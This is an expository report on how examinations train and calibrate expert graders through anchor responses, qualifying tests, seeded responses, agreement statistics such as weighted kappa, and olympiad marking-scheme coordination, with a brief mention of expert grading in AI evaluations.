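# Training and calibrating expert graders: anchor responses, qualifying tests and checks during grading

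## Why graders are standardized, and the terms used

Grader standardization is the set of procedures an examination uses to get many people to apply one scoring standard. Examinations need it when test takers produce their own answers, such as an essay, a mathematical proof or an interview with a patient, instead of choosing from a list. Testing specialists call such answers constructed responses. Scoring them usually takes a person who knows the subject, and a large examination needs many such people, each of whom sees only a small share of the work. Test takers do not choose their grader, and their scores should not depend on who it was. Examining bodies call graders raters, readers, markers, examiners or referees; this report uses "grader" for all of them.

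### How far competent graders differ

Left to themselves, competent graders score the same work very differently. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott gave the same English examination paper to 142 English teachers and asked each to score it out of 100. The scores ran from 50 to 98, as Meadows and Billington (2005) recount in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*. The scores spread even more widely when Starch and Elliott repeated the exercise with a geometry paper, although they had expected closer agreement in mathematics. They suspected that some teachers were taking off marks for untidy work while others ignored it. These results are close to a worst case, because each teacher saw only one paper and had nothing to compare it with.

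Half a century later, for *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 distinguished readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 1 would mean that they ranked and spaced the papers identically and 0 that their grades had no linear relation. The researchers deliberately left the grading uncontrolled to find out what people disagreed about. More than half of the variation was random or peculiar to one reader. Most of the rest came from five "schools of thought" about what makes writing good.

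Mathematicians can disagree widely even when scoring proofs. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) asked four mathematicians to score seven undergraduate proofs out of 10. On five of the seven, the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart. The professors agreed on what matters most in a proof, including logical correctness and clarity. They had difficulty judging how serious an error was and what misunderstanding had led the student to make it. Four graders is a small sample, but the study shows that graders who share the same values can still deduct different numbers of points for the same mistake.

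Subject knowledge does not give graders a common standard. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, states in a guide to its own scoring that "content knowledge alone is not sufficient" and that graders must also learn the procedures for the particular test. ETS (2010) asks every grader to apply the rubric, the written description of what earns each score, in the same way every time.

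Even trained graders fall short of that, and the shortfall can decide who passes. *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2021) studied a clinical examination at Keele University in which 113 medical students rotated through 12 stations, with an examiner scoring each performance out of 27. The examiners had practised on benchmark videos and attended a briefing. Eight separate groups of examiners saw different students, so a low average from one group might have meant strict examiners or weak students. To find out which, the researchers filmed a few students and asked examiners from every group to score the same films. After adjustment, the strictest group would have given a student of average ability 18.6 and the most lenient 20.5. Correcting for these differences changed one student's result with a pass mark of 16.0, and 18 students' results (15.9% of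 the class) with a pass mark of 18.7.

### Severity, inconsistency and drift

A grader's scores can go wrong in three ways, and each calls for its own remedy.

Severity is a steady tendency to score lower than other graders do, and leniency is the opposite. Clinical examiners call severe graders hawks and lenient ones doves. A severe grader may still put responses in exactly the right order. Meadows and Billington point out that a constant bias would not reduce reliability if one person graded everything, but it does when graders with different biases share the work. Even with a single grader, severity would still push some people below a fixed pass mark. Because the error is constant, exam organizers can in principle measure it and add the missing points back.

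Inconsistency is scatter in a grader's scores, with some too high and others too low in no steady direction. Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, list it with severity as a known fault of human graders. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points cannot correct it. Researchers can trace some of the scatter to causes that are still a matter of luck for the test taker, such as which essays the grader has just read. In a 1975 experiment that Meadows and Billington describe, student teachers gave two average essays significantly lower marks after reading five good essays than after reading five poor ones.

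Drift is a change over time in the standard that a grader, or a whole panel, applies. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, describe it as a change in how graders interpret and use the scoring criteria, within one scoring period or between periods. It can start quickly; Meadows and Billington cite a 1968 study in which graders of history papers were more severe on their second day than on their first. Drift also makes it harder to correct scores for a grader's severity, because a correction worked out on Monday may be wrong by Thursday.

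Anyone who checks graders should record the direction of each error as well as its size, because direction helps distinguish drift from inconsistency. At California State University, organisers put two essays into a very large batch and had the same readers score them again a year later on a six-point scale. The two scores were identical in only 20% of cases and within one point of each other in 58%. A single point, from 3 to 4, separated failing from passing. Something was wrong with the scoring, but these percentages don't show whether the readers had drifted or were inconsistent. Drift would have moved most scores in one direction, while inconsistency would have moved them in both directions, with the changes roughly cancelling out.

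### The sequence of safeguards

Large examinations guard against all three faults with a sequence of steps, which *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) sets out for ETS. Senior graders read many responses and choose some as anchor responses, which are real answers with an agreed score and an explanation. New graders train on the anchors and the rubric, then take a qualifying test, in which they must score a set of pre-scored responses accurately enough before they may grade live work. During live grading, supervisors mix more pre-scored responses, called seeded responses, unannounced into each grader's work. They also rescore a sample of each grader's work, which is called back-reading. Graders whose scoring has slipped, or who return after a long break, recalibrate to the standard through fresh pre-scored responses, feedback or discussion.

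An alternative to standardizing graders is to let them differ and average their scores, which can make scores more consistent. In a 1951 study that Meadows and Billington review, children wrote two essays a week apart. One marker's scores for the two essays correlated at 0.69 on average, while the combined scores of six markers correlated at 0.86. But six markers cost six times as much as one, and averaging reduces only the errors that differ from marker to marker, not a misreading of the rubric that all six share.

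Standardization can increase agreement between graders but make their scores less valid. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020), from an American non-profit that works on test design, describes a rubric that reserved its top score for a "thorough and accurate" explanation with at least two clearly supporting details. The revised version asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement between graders by up to 30%, and NCIEA reports no loss in what the scores measured. Stricter marking schemes will not always avoid such a loss, and Meadows and Billington warn that they can leave graders unable to reward a good answer that nobody foresaw. Graders can also agree more because they look at less of the response, or give the same wrong scores because they all follow a defective rubric. Higher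 agreement is therefore an improvement only if the rubric still describes what the examination is meant to test.

### Agreement, accuracy and weighted kappa

Exact agreement is the share of responses to which two graders give the same score. Accuracy is how closely a grader's scores match the consensus scores, which a panel of senior graders agrees on and the examination treats as correct. Accuracy can be calculated the same way as exact agreement, but it compares a grader with a standard rather than with another grader, who may be just as wrong.

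In a clinical experiment reported in *Standardized examinees*, Zimmermann and Kadmon (2020) trained students to act out a performance right at the pass mark, 17 points out of 25, and showed the films to ten experienced and ten inexperienced examiners. The experienced examiners gave 15.15 points on average and the inexperienced ones 13.50. Measured against the scripted level, both groups were severe, though the experienced examiners were closer. Without that reference, the scores would have suggested only that one group was more lenient than the other. However, the student actors strayed further from their scripts in the borderline roles than in the excellent ones, so some of the shortfall may reflect weaker performances than intended.

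Percentages of agreement are easy to explain but also easy to misread. If nine responses in ten deserve a 3, a grader who gives every response a 3 without reading it will be right 90% of the time. Meadows and Billington cite a demonstration that two judges can agree on 96% of cases while their scores correlate at only 0.39. Percentages also don't distinguish a one-point miss from a four-point miss.

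Quadratic weighted kappa is a statistic that tries to repair both defects. It compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

**weighted kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ chance-expected squared disagreement)**

The observed term is the average squared difference between the two scores on each response. Squaring makes a two-point difference count four times as much as a one-point difference. The chance-expected term is the average squared difference when every score in one set is paired with every score in the other, regardless of which response each belongs to. A value of 1 means the scores are identical, 0 means they match no better than a random shuffle would, and a negative value means they match worse than that.

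Suppose a panel's consensus scores for four responses are 2, 3, 3 and 4. Graders A and B each give 3, 4, 4 and 5. Grader C gives 3, 2, 4 and 3.

| | Scores | Exact match with consensus | Correlation with consensus | Weighted kappa against consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Grader B | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Grader C | 3, 2, 4, 3 | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

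A and B give the same score to every response, so their exact agreement is 100% and the weighted kappa between them is 1, but none of their scores is correct. Their scores still correlate perfectly with the consensus, because a constant shift doesn't change a correlation. A is one point off the consensus on every response, so the observed squared disagreement is 1. The squared differences for the 16 possible pairings of a consensus score with one of A's scores add up to 32, an average of 2. The weighted kappa of A against the consensus is therefore 1 − 1/2, or 0.5.

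If these responses were double-scored and only agreement were checked, A and B would appear flawless. McCaffrey and colleagues explain in a footnote that an error all graders make never appears as a difference between two graders' scores. NCIEA likewise holds that agreement statistics cannot establish how much graders err or in what way. Low agreement is a reliable sign of a problem, but graders who agree closely may still share the wrong standard. This is why examinations use pre-scored responses despite the expense.

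Grader C is also off by exactly one point on every response, but alternates between too high and too low. C's average is correct, so C is neither severe nor lenient, but the scores carry no information about which responses are better. Subtracting a point from each of A's scores would correct them all, but no comparable adjustment would correct C's.

Weighted kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how far apart the responses are. If four responses have consensus scores of 1, 3, 3 and 5 and a grader gives them 2, 4, 4 and 6, the grader is again one point too lenient on every response, but the chance-expected disagreement is now 5 and the kappa rises to 0.8. In one of the hypothetical testing programmes described by McCaffrey and colleagues, accuracy against pre-scored responses triggers an investigation only if it falls below 0.8, so this grader would not trigger one. Short scales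 also tend to lower weighted kappa and raise exact agreement. McCaffrey and colleagues therefore decline to name one threshold for all tests and recommend using several measures together. A sensible minimum is the kappa against consensus scores, the exact match rate and the average signed difference, which would have exposed A and B immediately.

All of these figures are calculated on the assumption that the consensus score is correct, but its accuracy depends on the panel that set it. McCaffrey and colleagues want it to reflect the judgement of several experts, and they note that a supervisor's score in back-reading does not meet this requirement. Back-reading therefore measures agreement with one senior person, who may be a severe grader or may have drifted from the scoring standard.

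### Expert graders in AI evaluation

Evaluations of AI systems now depend on expert graders because many of the tasks, such as writing a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, can't be scored with an answer key. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) relies on human experts for its main results, even though the same team built an automatic grader. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of automated grading of university-level proofs, used more than 1,000 hours of work from 48 experts. The anchors, tests and checks used in examinations were developed for large numbers of responses written by people. It is unclear how well they carry over to AI evaluations, where a single response can take an hour to grade and contains errors that people seldom make.

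## Choosing anchor responses

Training, testing and checking graders requires a set of responses whose scores are already settled. Range-finding is the process of choosing real responses for this set and agreeing on their scores. The name comes from the need to find examples across the full range of scores, according to Poor's *Methods for range finding of open-ended assessments*, a patent on ways to speed up the process.

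### Agreeing on scores

The usual panel is a team of content experts and scoring specialists, according to Poor. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American school students, relies on a standing committee of educators, subject experts and curriculum specialists. This committee also oversees the test's development, according to NCES, the federal statistics centre that runs NAEP. In Massachusetts, a contractor and the state education department share the work. Under the scoring specifications in MCAS (2018), the technical report on the state's tests, the contractor's staff pick the candidate responses, both sides discuss them, and the department decides the final scores. McCaffrey and colleagues expect any senior graders on the panel to have consistently met the programme's accuracy standards. They also advise recording the panel members' names and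 qualifications, which lets outsiders see later who set the standard.

The candidate responses usually come from a pilot or field test. NAEP tries out every question on a national sample of students and gets about 500 responses to each. NCES supplies 200 sample responses per question for the selection. In Massachusetts, the contractor's staff read unscored field-test responses and assemble a pack for the committee. The pack starts with 12 or 13 suggested anchors, followed by 75 to 100 more responses if the question asks students to draw evidence from a text, or 30 to 45 more for other open questions.

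Panel members should score each response alone before they discuss it, because the spread of their first scores is the best sign of how clear the response is. In the traditional method that Poor describes, though, one member finds a likely example of a score and at least one other confirms it, which is a weak check if the second person already knows what the first one thinks. Massachusetts does better by leaving scores and annotations off the packs. It would help to shuffle the responses too, because they run from best to worst and a committee member can still guess roughly what score the staff had in mind.

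The panel then has to resolve its differences through discussion rather than by averaging the scores. If two members give a response a 2 and two give it a 4, the average is a 3, which nobody thought was right. The panel needs to find out what each pair noticed or overlooked. If the members still cannot agree, they should leave the response out of the anchors, since McCaffrey and colleagues warn that an example without a definite score can cause graders to make errors during live grading.

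For each response it keeps, the panel records the agreed score and an annotation, which is a short written reason for the score. *Constructed Response Scoring Training* (2023), a set of slides for a social studies test, directs annotators to use the rubric's language, focus on the response's strengths or weaknesses, and quote the response where that helps. One two-point question asked students to define mercantilism and explain how it helped cause the American Revolution. Two of the anchors earned one point each. One student got the definition wrong but mentioned the colonists' boycott of taxed imports, while the other defined the policy adequately but did not connect it with the Revolution. The two annotations together show graders that either half of the answer earns a point.

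Annotations can also leave out what a grader most needs to know. In the same slides, a student who wrote that a territory is "only allowed to trade with their mother-country" received credit for the definition. Another student, who wrote that a strong government takes control and "forces it to only trade with them", did not receive credit. The annotations state that the first definition is correct and the second is not, without naming what the second one lacks. The full answers may differ more than these phrases do, but an annotation should still name the missing element, because a grader who meets a third wording would otherwise have little guidance on how to score it.

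### Rewriting a vague rubric

Sometimes a panel cannot agree on a response because the rubric is vague, and discussing the response further will not help. For this reason, NAEP's content experts first check student papers against the scoring guide and refine the guide, and only then select examples and practice papers. The pilot also shows whether students understood the question as its writers intended. NCES's *Score the Assessment* describes pilot scoring as the stage for finding mismatches between what the test developers expected and what students wrote. Mathematical olympiads cannot pilot their marking schemes this way because they write them before any contestant's solution exists.

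The rubric revision described earlier, which replaced a "thorough and accurate" explanation with a required concept and two supporting details, is an example of such a refinement. NCIEA takes it from a 2014 report by Leacock, Gonzalez and Conarroe on writing rubrics for the automated scoring of short answers. Under the old wording, two panel members could find the same two details in a response and still disagree about whether the explanation was thorough. Under the new wording, the panel has to decide in advance which concept is required, so graders can look for that concept instead of each making the difficult judgement again for every response.

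The gain in agreement of up to 30% is the best result from changes of this kind, and NCIEA doesn't give the average. The new wording also no longer requires a thorough explanation or details that "clearly" support the argument, so a muddled answer with the right concept and two relevant details might now earn full marks. The panel can test for this by applying the revised rubric to the responses it already has. If an answer that everyone considers weak gets the top score, the revised rubric is too lenient. The panel must also review the scores it agreed on before the change, because they were based on the old wording.

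After the panel has finished, NAEP's trainers and supervisors keep notes on every scoring decision and continue to adjust the scoring guides, anchors and practice sets as they train graders. They make these adjustments often in pilot scoring and much less once the results count.

### Sorting responses into sets

Examinations use pre-scored responses for four purposes but should not use the same response for all of them. A grader who has seen a response and its score during training may simply remember the score when the response appears in a test.

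According to NCES's *Training Packets* (2008), each NAEP grader received a packet containing the question, any accompanying reading passage or map, the scoring guide, the anchor papers, one or more practice sets, and the qualifying sets. The trainer read aloud the question and then the description of each score level, before taking the group through the anchor papers and then the practice papers. For longer questions and the more complex short ones, NCES's *Qualifying Sets* specified two sets of 10 to 12 papers that covered the range of scores and the common kinds of student answer. Staff put the papers in random order and numbered the two sets differently so that graders could not infer a score from a paper's position.

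Seeded responses do not appear in the packet, because graders must not know which ones they are. The sets differ mainly in when the grader learns the agreed score, and that timing affects which responses suit each set.

| Set | When graders learn the agreed score | Suitable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Before they score anything | Clear examples of every score, reached in different ways |
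| Practice | After scoring each response | Borderline and unusual responses, with explanations |
| Qualifying | After finishing the whole set | Responses that the training has prepared graders to score |
| Seeded | Only afterwards, as feedback | Responses whose score the experts do not dispute |

These sets use many responses. Massachusetts requires 12 or 13 anchors, 4 to 12 practice papers and 10 papers in a qualifying set, plus a second qualifying set for graders who fail the first. That makes 36 to 45 responses, not counting any for seeding. The larger packs hold 87 to 113 responses, so the committee can reject many of them. The smaller packs hold only 42 to 58, which may be why the specifications let staff add to the qualifying set after the meeting. Several members of the scoring staff have to agree on the score of an added response, but graders may then have to match scores that the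 full committee never discussed.

### Clear, borderline and unusual responses

Clear examples make the best anchors because graders can see what a score means without following an argument about it. But many live responses fall between two scores, and graders need the most help with those. The usual solution is to teach the clear cases first and put the borderline ones in the practice sets, where a trainer can explain which score each one should get. *Constructed Response Scoring Training* assigns borderline papers to the practice set, and MCAS trainers spend much of the practice review on the lines between neighbouring scores.

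Some boundaries between scores deserve more attention than others. The State of Oregon's guide to scoring high school writing concentrates on the difference between a 3 and a 4 on its six-point scale, which determines whether a student meets the standard for a diploma and is the decision graders face most often. The guide includes only a few papers from the top and bottom of the scale and advises against spending limited time on whether a paper is a 5 or a 6. This makes sense when the only result that matters is whether a student passes. An examination that also awards distinctions or ranks its candidates would need to give more time to the upper scores.

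Oregon also points out that a strong 3 looks very different from a weak one, so a single anchor per score is not enough. In some subjects, NAEP's qualifying sets include both a high 2 and a low 2. A response near the edge of a score can still have a definite score. Qualifying and seeded sets should exclude responses on which the experts remain divided, because a grader who misses the assigned score on one of these may not have made a mistake.

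Anchors for the same score should also differ in approach. McCaffrey and colleagues ask for written examples that vary in grammar, vocabulary and length, and spoken examples that vary in accent, tone and speed. They also want the examples to reflect the backgrounds of test takers. If every top-scoring anchor is a long essay, graders may come to treat length as a requirement, even though the rubric does not mention it.

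Graders need specific training on unusual responses. Massachusetts's practice sets include papers that are shorter than normal, take an unexpected approach, or combine very strong and very weak features. McCaffrey and colleagues say graders should also know how to handle responses that are off-topic or impossible to score, and when to pass them to someone more senior. Organisers cannot foresee all such cases, so Massachusetts held a separate meeting after scoring its older high school writing test to review a sample of the essays that graders had marked as unscorable. Participants sorted these essays into types, such as off-topic essays and plot summaries, and staff then applied the resulting rules to every essay that graders had set aside.

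### Finding rare high scores

Most responses in a sample tend to cluster around one or two scores, so a panel soon has more middling examples than it can use and few or none at the top. The problem is worst in tests that are meant to identify very high standards. Poor reports that panels often resort to skimming the pile for anything that looks good, and that they may go through every response without finding enough. The Massachusetts specifications allow for this by requiring an example of each score only when one is available. If there is no example of the top score, graders have to apply it from the rubric's description alone.

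Poor's patented solution uses other information about the test takers to predict which responses are likely to be good. A computer links each response to an indicator such as the student's multiple-choice score, results on an earlier test, course grades, or a rating by the teacher. The panel starts with an ordinary sample. When it has too few responses at some score, it asks for more from students whose indicator falls in a chosen range. In Poor's example, a panel looking for a 5 or 6 on a six-point scale asks for responses from students who scored between 90 and 100 on the multiple-choice section. The experts still read and score every response themselves, and use the indicator only to choose which ones to read first.

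An invented example shows how much reading this might save. Suppose 2% of essays deserve a 6, and half of these come from the tenth of students with the best multiple-choice scores, so that 10% of the essays in that group deserve a 6. A panel that needs five examples would then read about 50 essays from that group instead of about 250 from all students. The saving depends on how well the indicator predicts writing quality.

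The method carries two risks. If the panel knows that an essay comes from the list of strong students, it may expect a high score and give one. Mixing in essays from other students and hiding the indicator would guard against this. The search also favours students who are good at both parts of the test and may miss an excellent writer who does poorly on multiple-choice questions. Top anchors found only this way could be more alike than top responses really are, so some should come from the ordinary sample.

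### Different anchors, different standard

Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2003), in *Operationalizing the Rubric*, tested the effect of changing the anchors while keeping the rubric the same. They used writing by 317 students in grade 3, 180 in grade 5 and 172 in grade 8. Twelve graders scored it with anchors from all three grades, and six or seven graders per grade scored the same writing with anchors from that grade alone. The graders' judgments of quality depended on which anchors they had used. The journal article on the experiment, *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009), reports that the two sets of scores differed in rank order as well as in size.

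The difference in size is easy to understand, since a story that stands out among the work of eight-year-olds may look ordinary next to the work of thirteen-year-olds. The change in rank order is more serious, because adding or subtracting points cannot undo it. It suggests that the anchors influenced which qualities graders rewarded, not just how strictly they graded.

The two conditions used different groups of graders, so some of the difference could have come from the graders rather than the anchors. The researchers analysed the scores with Rasch models, which estimate the severity of graders separately from the quality of the writing, and assumed that the anchors were the cause. The change in rank order gives this some support, because a group that was only more severe would have kept the same order. But graders are also inconsistent, so even two groups using identical anchors would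 not have produced exactly the same order. The experiment makes it likely that anchors shift the standard, but it doesn't show how much of the reordering they caused.

In an earlier exercise, in the summer of 1991, Linn, Kiplinger and colleagues (1992) brought together trained graders from ten states to score student writing from one another's states, each using their own state's procedures. The states ranked the papers in much the same way but sometimes gave them very different scores. Their procedures differed in more than the anchors, so the exercise cannot isolate the effect of anchors, which Popp and colleagues tried to do.

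An examination that publishes its rubric but not its anchors has published only part of its standard. Organisers also have to decide what a score should mean before they choose the anchors. If all the anchors come from one grade, a 4 means good work for a student of that age. Using anchors from several grades makes a 4 mean the same quality of writing at any age, which a school needs to measure progress from one grade to the next.

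### Retiring anchors

Pre-scored responses need regular review, because live grading can show that an agreed score was wrong or that a response was less clear than the panel thought. McCaffrey and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical essay test scored from 1 to 5. Every quarter, staff look at how graders have scored each qualifying and seeded response. They review a response if fewer than 60% of its scores match the agreed score exactly, or if 3% or more are discrepant, which usually means at least two points away. In a second hypothetical programme with shorter scales, the minimum for exact matches is 70% when there are three possible scores and 80% when there are two. The higher minimums are reasonable, because graders match the agreed score by chance more often when there are fewer possible scores.

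When a response falls below the limit, a content expert rereads it and decides whether the agreed score was right. If the score was wrong, staff remove the response and replace it. If the response is too close to the line between two scores, they can move it to the training materials and add an explanation. If the score is right and the response is clear, the response should stay, because the problem lies with the graders.

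There are good reasons not to remove responses on the percentages alone. Staff in the second programme normally wait until a response has 50 scores, but percentages from a sample that small are imprecise. If graders would match the agreed score on an essay 65% of the time in the long run, the figure in a sample of 50 would still fall below 60% nearly one time in five. Two discrepant scores out of 50 would also exceed the 3% limit. Moreover, removing every response that graders found difficult would leave only easy ones, so the graders' measured accuracy would rise although their scoring had not improved.

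Anchors can also become outdated even if their scores remain correct. McCaffrey and colleagues warn that test takers may change how they respond over time, so that old examples no longer resemble the work graders see. Massachusetts addresses this by adding practice and qualifying papers that reflect trends its staff noticed in field-test answers. Bang reports in *Reliability of National Writing Project's Analytic Writing Continuum Assessment System* that the National Writing Project, an American network of writing teachers, has its range-finding team review the anchor, calibration and training papers every year.

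New anchors may shift the standard even if the rubric stays the same, so an examination that compares results across years should replace only a few at a time. The panel can score each proposed anchor against the ones that remain, and try it as a seeded response before adopting it.

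## Olympiad grading: marking schemes written before any solution is seen

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Its graders settle the marking scheme for each problem, a list of which steps earn which points, before any contestant has read the problem, so they work without anchor responses. After the exam, they agree on every score with representatives of the contestant's country, in a procedure called coordination.

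A record field of about 680 contestants from more than 120 countries and regions competed in Shanghai in July 2026, as 任 (2026) reported in *2026年第67届国际数学奥林匹克开幕式在沪举行*. Each contestant had six problems, which makes about 4,000 solutions to grade, many of them not in English.

### Coordination step by step

The host country provides the graders, whom the IMO calls coordinators. Each problem has its own team, led by a problem captain, and a chief coordinator oversees all six teams. At the 2002 IMO in Glasgow, each team had eight members. *De Internationale Wiskunde Olympiade* (Verhoeff, 2003) names the Fields medallist Tim Gowers among the coordinators there.

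Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025 who blogs as vEnhance, writes in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that all the coordinators first try the problem themselves. Only then do they meet to discuss possible solutions and draft the scheme. In 2026, coordinators were scheduled to arrive on 12 July, only three days before the first exam on 15 July.

The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) require the Jury to approve the marking schemes before the contest. The Jury consists of a chair and the leaders of the national teams, who will later argue for their own contestants' scores. The timing is good because leaders don't yet know what their students will write, so they cannot shape a scheme to raise the score of a particular solution. They may still favour a scheme that suits their team's training.

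After the exam, each leader and deputy leader read their own team's solutions while the coordinators read copies independently, both using the approved scheme. Two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy to compare scores, and they sign a form when they agree. The 2002 contest needed more than 500 of these meetings over two days. Because the coordinators work for the host country, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem act as coordinators for the host's own contestants, with the problem captain's help.

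If the two sides cannot agree on a score, the problem captain tries to settle it, and then the chief coordinator tries. If the leader still objects, the chief coordinator recommends a score to the Jury, which decides. Disputes seldom get that far. Verhoeff reports that the two sides agreed on every final score in 2002, and the mathematician Imre Leader, who had briefed the coordinators, told Chen that no dispute in 2024 came close to reaching the Jury.

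The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) sends unresolved disputes to a committee of seven leaders. Under EGMO's *Guidelines for the Appeal Committee*, the committee hears both sides, and each side must suggest a score. Members involved in an appeal step aside. The committee must follow the approved marking scheme and can change it only in special situations, with the consent of the Jury's chair and the chief coordinator. This restriction protects contestants whose leaders did not appeal, because the committee could otherwise relax the scheme for one contestant after everyone else had been scored under the stricter version.

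### Separating solved from unsolved problems

Each solution gets a whole number of points from 0 to 7. Verhoeff and Chen's *Contest Rules FAQs* (2024) gives these scores nearly the same meanings.

| Score | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| 7 | Complete solution |
| 6 | Tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired |
| 5 | Small gap or mistake that is not central |
| 3 or 4 | Rare; mostly two-part problems and odd cases |
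| 2 | Substantial progress |
| 1 | Some non-trivial progress |
| 0 | Only special cases, or a lot of writing that leads nowhere |

A coordinator first decides whether the contestant has essentially solved the problem. If so, the solution is called a "7−", and the score starts at 7 and comes down for errors. If not, it is called a "0+", and the score starts at 0 and goes up for progress. Few solutions score in the middle. At the 2002 contest, 166 of the 2,874 scores (about 6%) were a 3 or a 4, and 108 of those came from a single problem with two separate parts.

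*Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025), written for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), explains why graders want this gap. A contestant's total should be roughly seven times the number of problems solved. Chen imagines one contestant who solves problems 1 and 2 and gets 14 points. Another also solves two problems, 1 and 3, but gets 19 points because a generous captain gave 5 points of partial credit on problem 2. Chen would therefore give incomplete solutions no more than about 2 points. He concedes that low scores may discourage students, and notes that the IMO is more generous with partial credit than American contests are.

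The points for separate steps often do not add up to the score for a complete solution. For a two-part problem, graders may use a rule they call "2 + 2 = 7", meaning that either half alone earns 2 points and both together earn 7. The marking scheme for a 2020 USEMO geometry problem had four steps worth 1, 1, 2 and 0 points. Proving the first three earned 4 points. The fourth earned nothing alone, but proving all four completed the solution and earned 7.

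Marking schemes also need a rule for combining deductions. In the scheme for a 2021 number theory problem, a complete solution lost points only for its worst error, so two one-point errors left a contestant with 6 out of 7. In a 2019 algebra scheme, deductions added up, so two one-point errors would have left 5. Either rule is defensible, but graders who have to guess the rule will give different scores to the same work. Chen tells captains to state it in the scheme.

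He also advises against awarding a point for naming a relevant theorem. The contestant should have to apply the theorem and draw a useful conclusion. For a similar reason, when an IMO problem asks for all solutions of an equation, a correct answer on its own usually earns nothing. Verhoeff explains that contestants can often find the solutions by patient trial and error, and that the hard part is proving there are no others.

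A marking scheme needs enough detail for graders to score the normal solutions. It does not have to cover every possible solution, which Chen considers impossible for most problems. Strange cases go to the problem captain, who decides all of them personally and can therefore judge them consistently.

The captain and the small team replace much of what anchors provide in essay scoring. Eight coordinators who have built a scheme together already share an understanding of it, and each then reads many solutions to the same problem (about 100 at Chen's table in 2025). But if the captain is too severe, the whole team may be too, and there are no pre-scored solutions to reveal it.

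### The snail problem and problem 3

In 2024 Chen's team had problem 5, about a snail named Turbo who must cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column contains more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he returns to the top row but remembers where it was. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success, which is three.

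The coordinators classified essentially all the strategies that achieve this minimum. Chen calls the classification essential to their work. One of the hardest parts of writing an IMO marking scheme is usually that nobody has seen any student papers yet, but here the team could deduce what a correct solution had to look like.

The first draft of the scheme still took most of a day. It had items labelled A to K, but only G and H, worth one point each, mattered for almost all solutions. Item G covered the easier case, in which the first monster Turbo meets is not at the edge of the grid. The rest of that monster's column must be clear, so Turbo only has to step around the monster and into the column below it. The one monster in the next row can block his way on the left or the right but not both, so two more attempts are enough. Item H was for the harder case, where contestants needed the idea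 of finding two monsters and cutting in behind the one nearer the top. Chen read from about three in the afternoon until one in the morning, and most solutions scored 0, 1 (for item G) or 7.

The two items were hard to define in words because the definitions had to fit every possible solution, although the coordinators had spent the day on the problem and knew what they meant. Their wording was clumsy but mathematically airtight, and Chen drew most of an appendix of figures to illustrate it. He then spent most of several meetings explaining G and H to leaders, using the same figures. The leaders knew mathematics and had the scheme in front of them, but still needed the explanation. Graders who join after a scheme is written are likely to need worked examples too, even if the text may be enough for the people who wrote it.

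In 2025 Chen worked on problem 3, which was about functions f on the positive integers that satisfy a certain divisibility condition. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is always at most cn. Correct solutions were again similar, though less so than in the snail problem, and the team assigned points to milestones that nearly all correct solutions included.

The team had more trouble predicting mistakes. The coordinators argued at length about a deduction that Chen thinks they never applied, and they had not planned for several mistakes that did come up. Some contestants proved the important fact that f(p) = 1 for large primes p, but only under an assumption they had not proved. Others gave too small a value for c because of a fixable slip in a calculation, or constructed an example that was wrong only at f(2).

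Testing the scheme on real solutions might have revealed these cases before it was final. USEMO captains draft their schemes in the first days after the contest, test them on a few randomly chosen papers, and declare them ready by the end of the week. The IMO skips this test so that leaders have to approve the schemes before they know what their students wrote. An organiser who doesn't face that kind of lobbying, such as an evaluator applying an olympiad scheme to AI-written proofs, has little reason to skip it.

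By Chen's account, the gaps in the 2025 scheme did limited harm. He thinks problem 3 was the cleanest to coordinate that year and that most of the others went badly. But the scheme was strict, and several times he had to call the captain over to assure a leader of this. Leaders had good reason to ask, because losing one more point could mean missing a gold medal. The cut-off for gold was 35 points, according to the IMO's *Results*, and Chen reports that 45 contestants scored exactly that.

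### A second reader who wants a higher score

Chen repeats a joke that leaders are defence lawyers and coordinators are prosecutors, though he finds the meetings much friendlier than that. Leaders want their students to do well, so they read closely and often work hard to see how an unfinished argument could be completed, particularly when the approach is unusual. A coordinator with 100 solutions to read may not do the same. Leaders can also usually read the contestant's language, which many coordinators cannot.

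Coordinators have seen many other contestants' approaches to the problem, which sometimes helps the contestant being graded. At the online contest in 2020, Chen offered a higher score than the leader had proposed in quite a few cases, because he had deciphered a passage that matched an item in the scheme.

Reading every solution this many times takes a lot of time. The organisers of EGMO 2020 planned for about 40 coordinators to handle just over 1,200 solutions, with two coordinators, a leader and a deputy checking each one. At the 2002 IMO, a meeting about one country's solutions to one problem lasted 30 to 45 minutes. For a full team of six, that is 5 to 8 minutes per solution, or 20 to 30 minutes for the four people present combined, in addition to the time each had spent reading.

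Leaders also have more reason to object to a score that is too low than to one that is too high, even though the IMO's rules ask them to seek fair scores that follow the scheme. Scores that are too generous are therefore more likely to go uncorrected at the meeting than scores that are too harsh.

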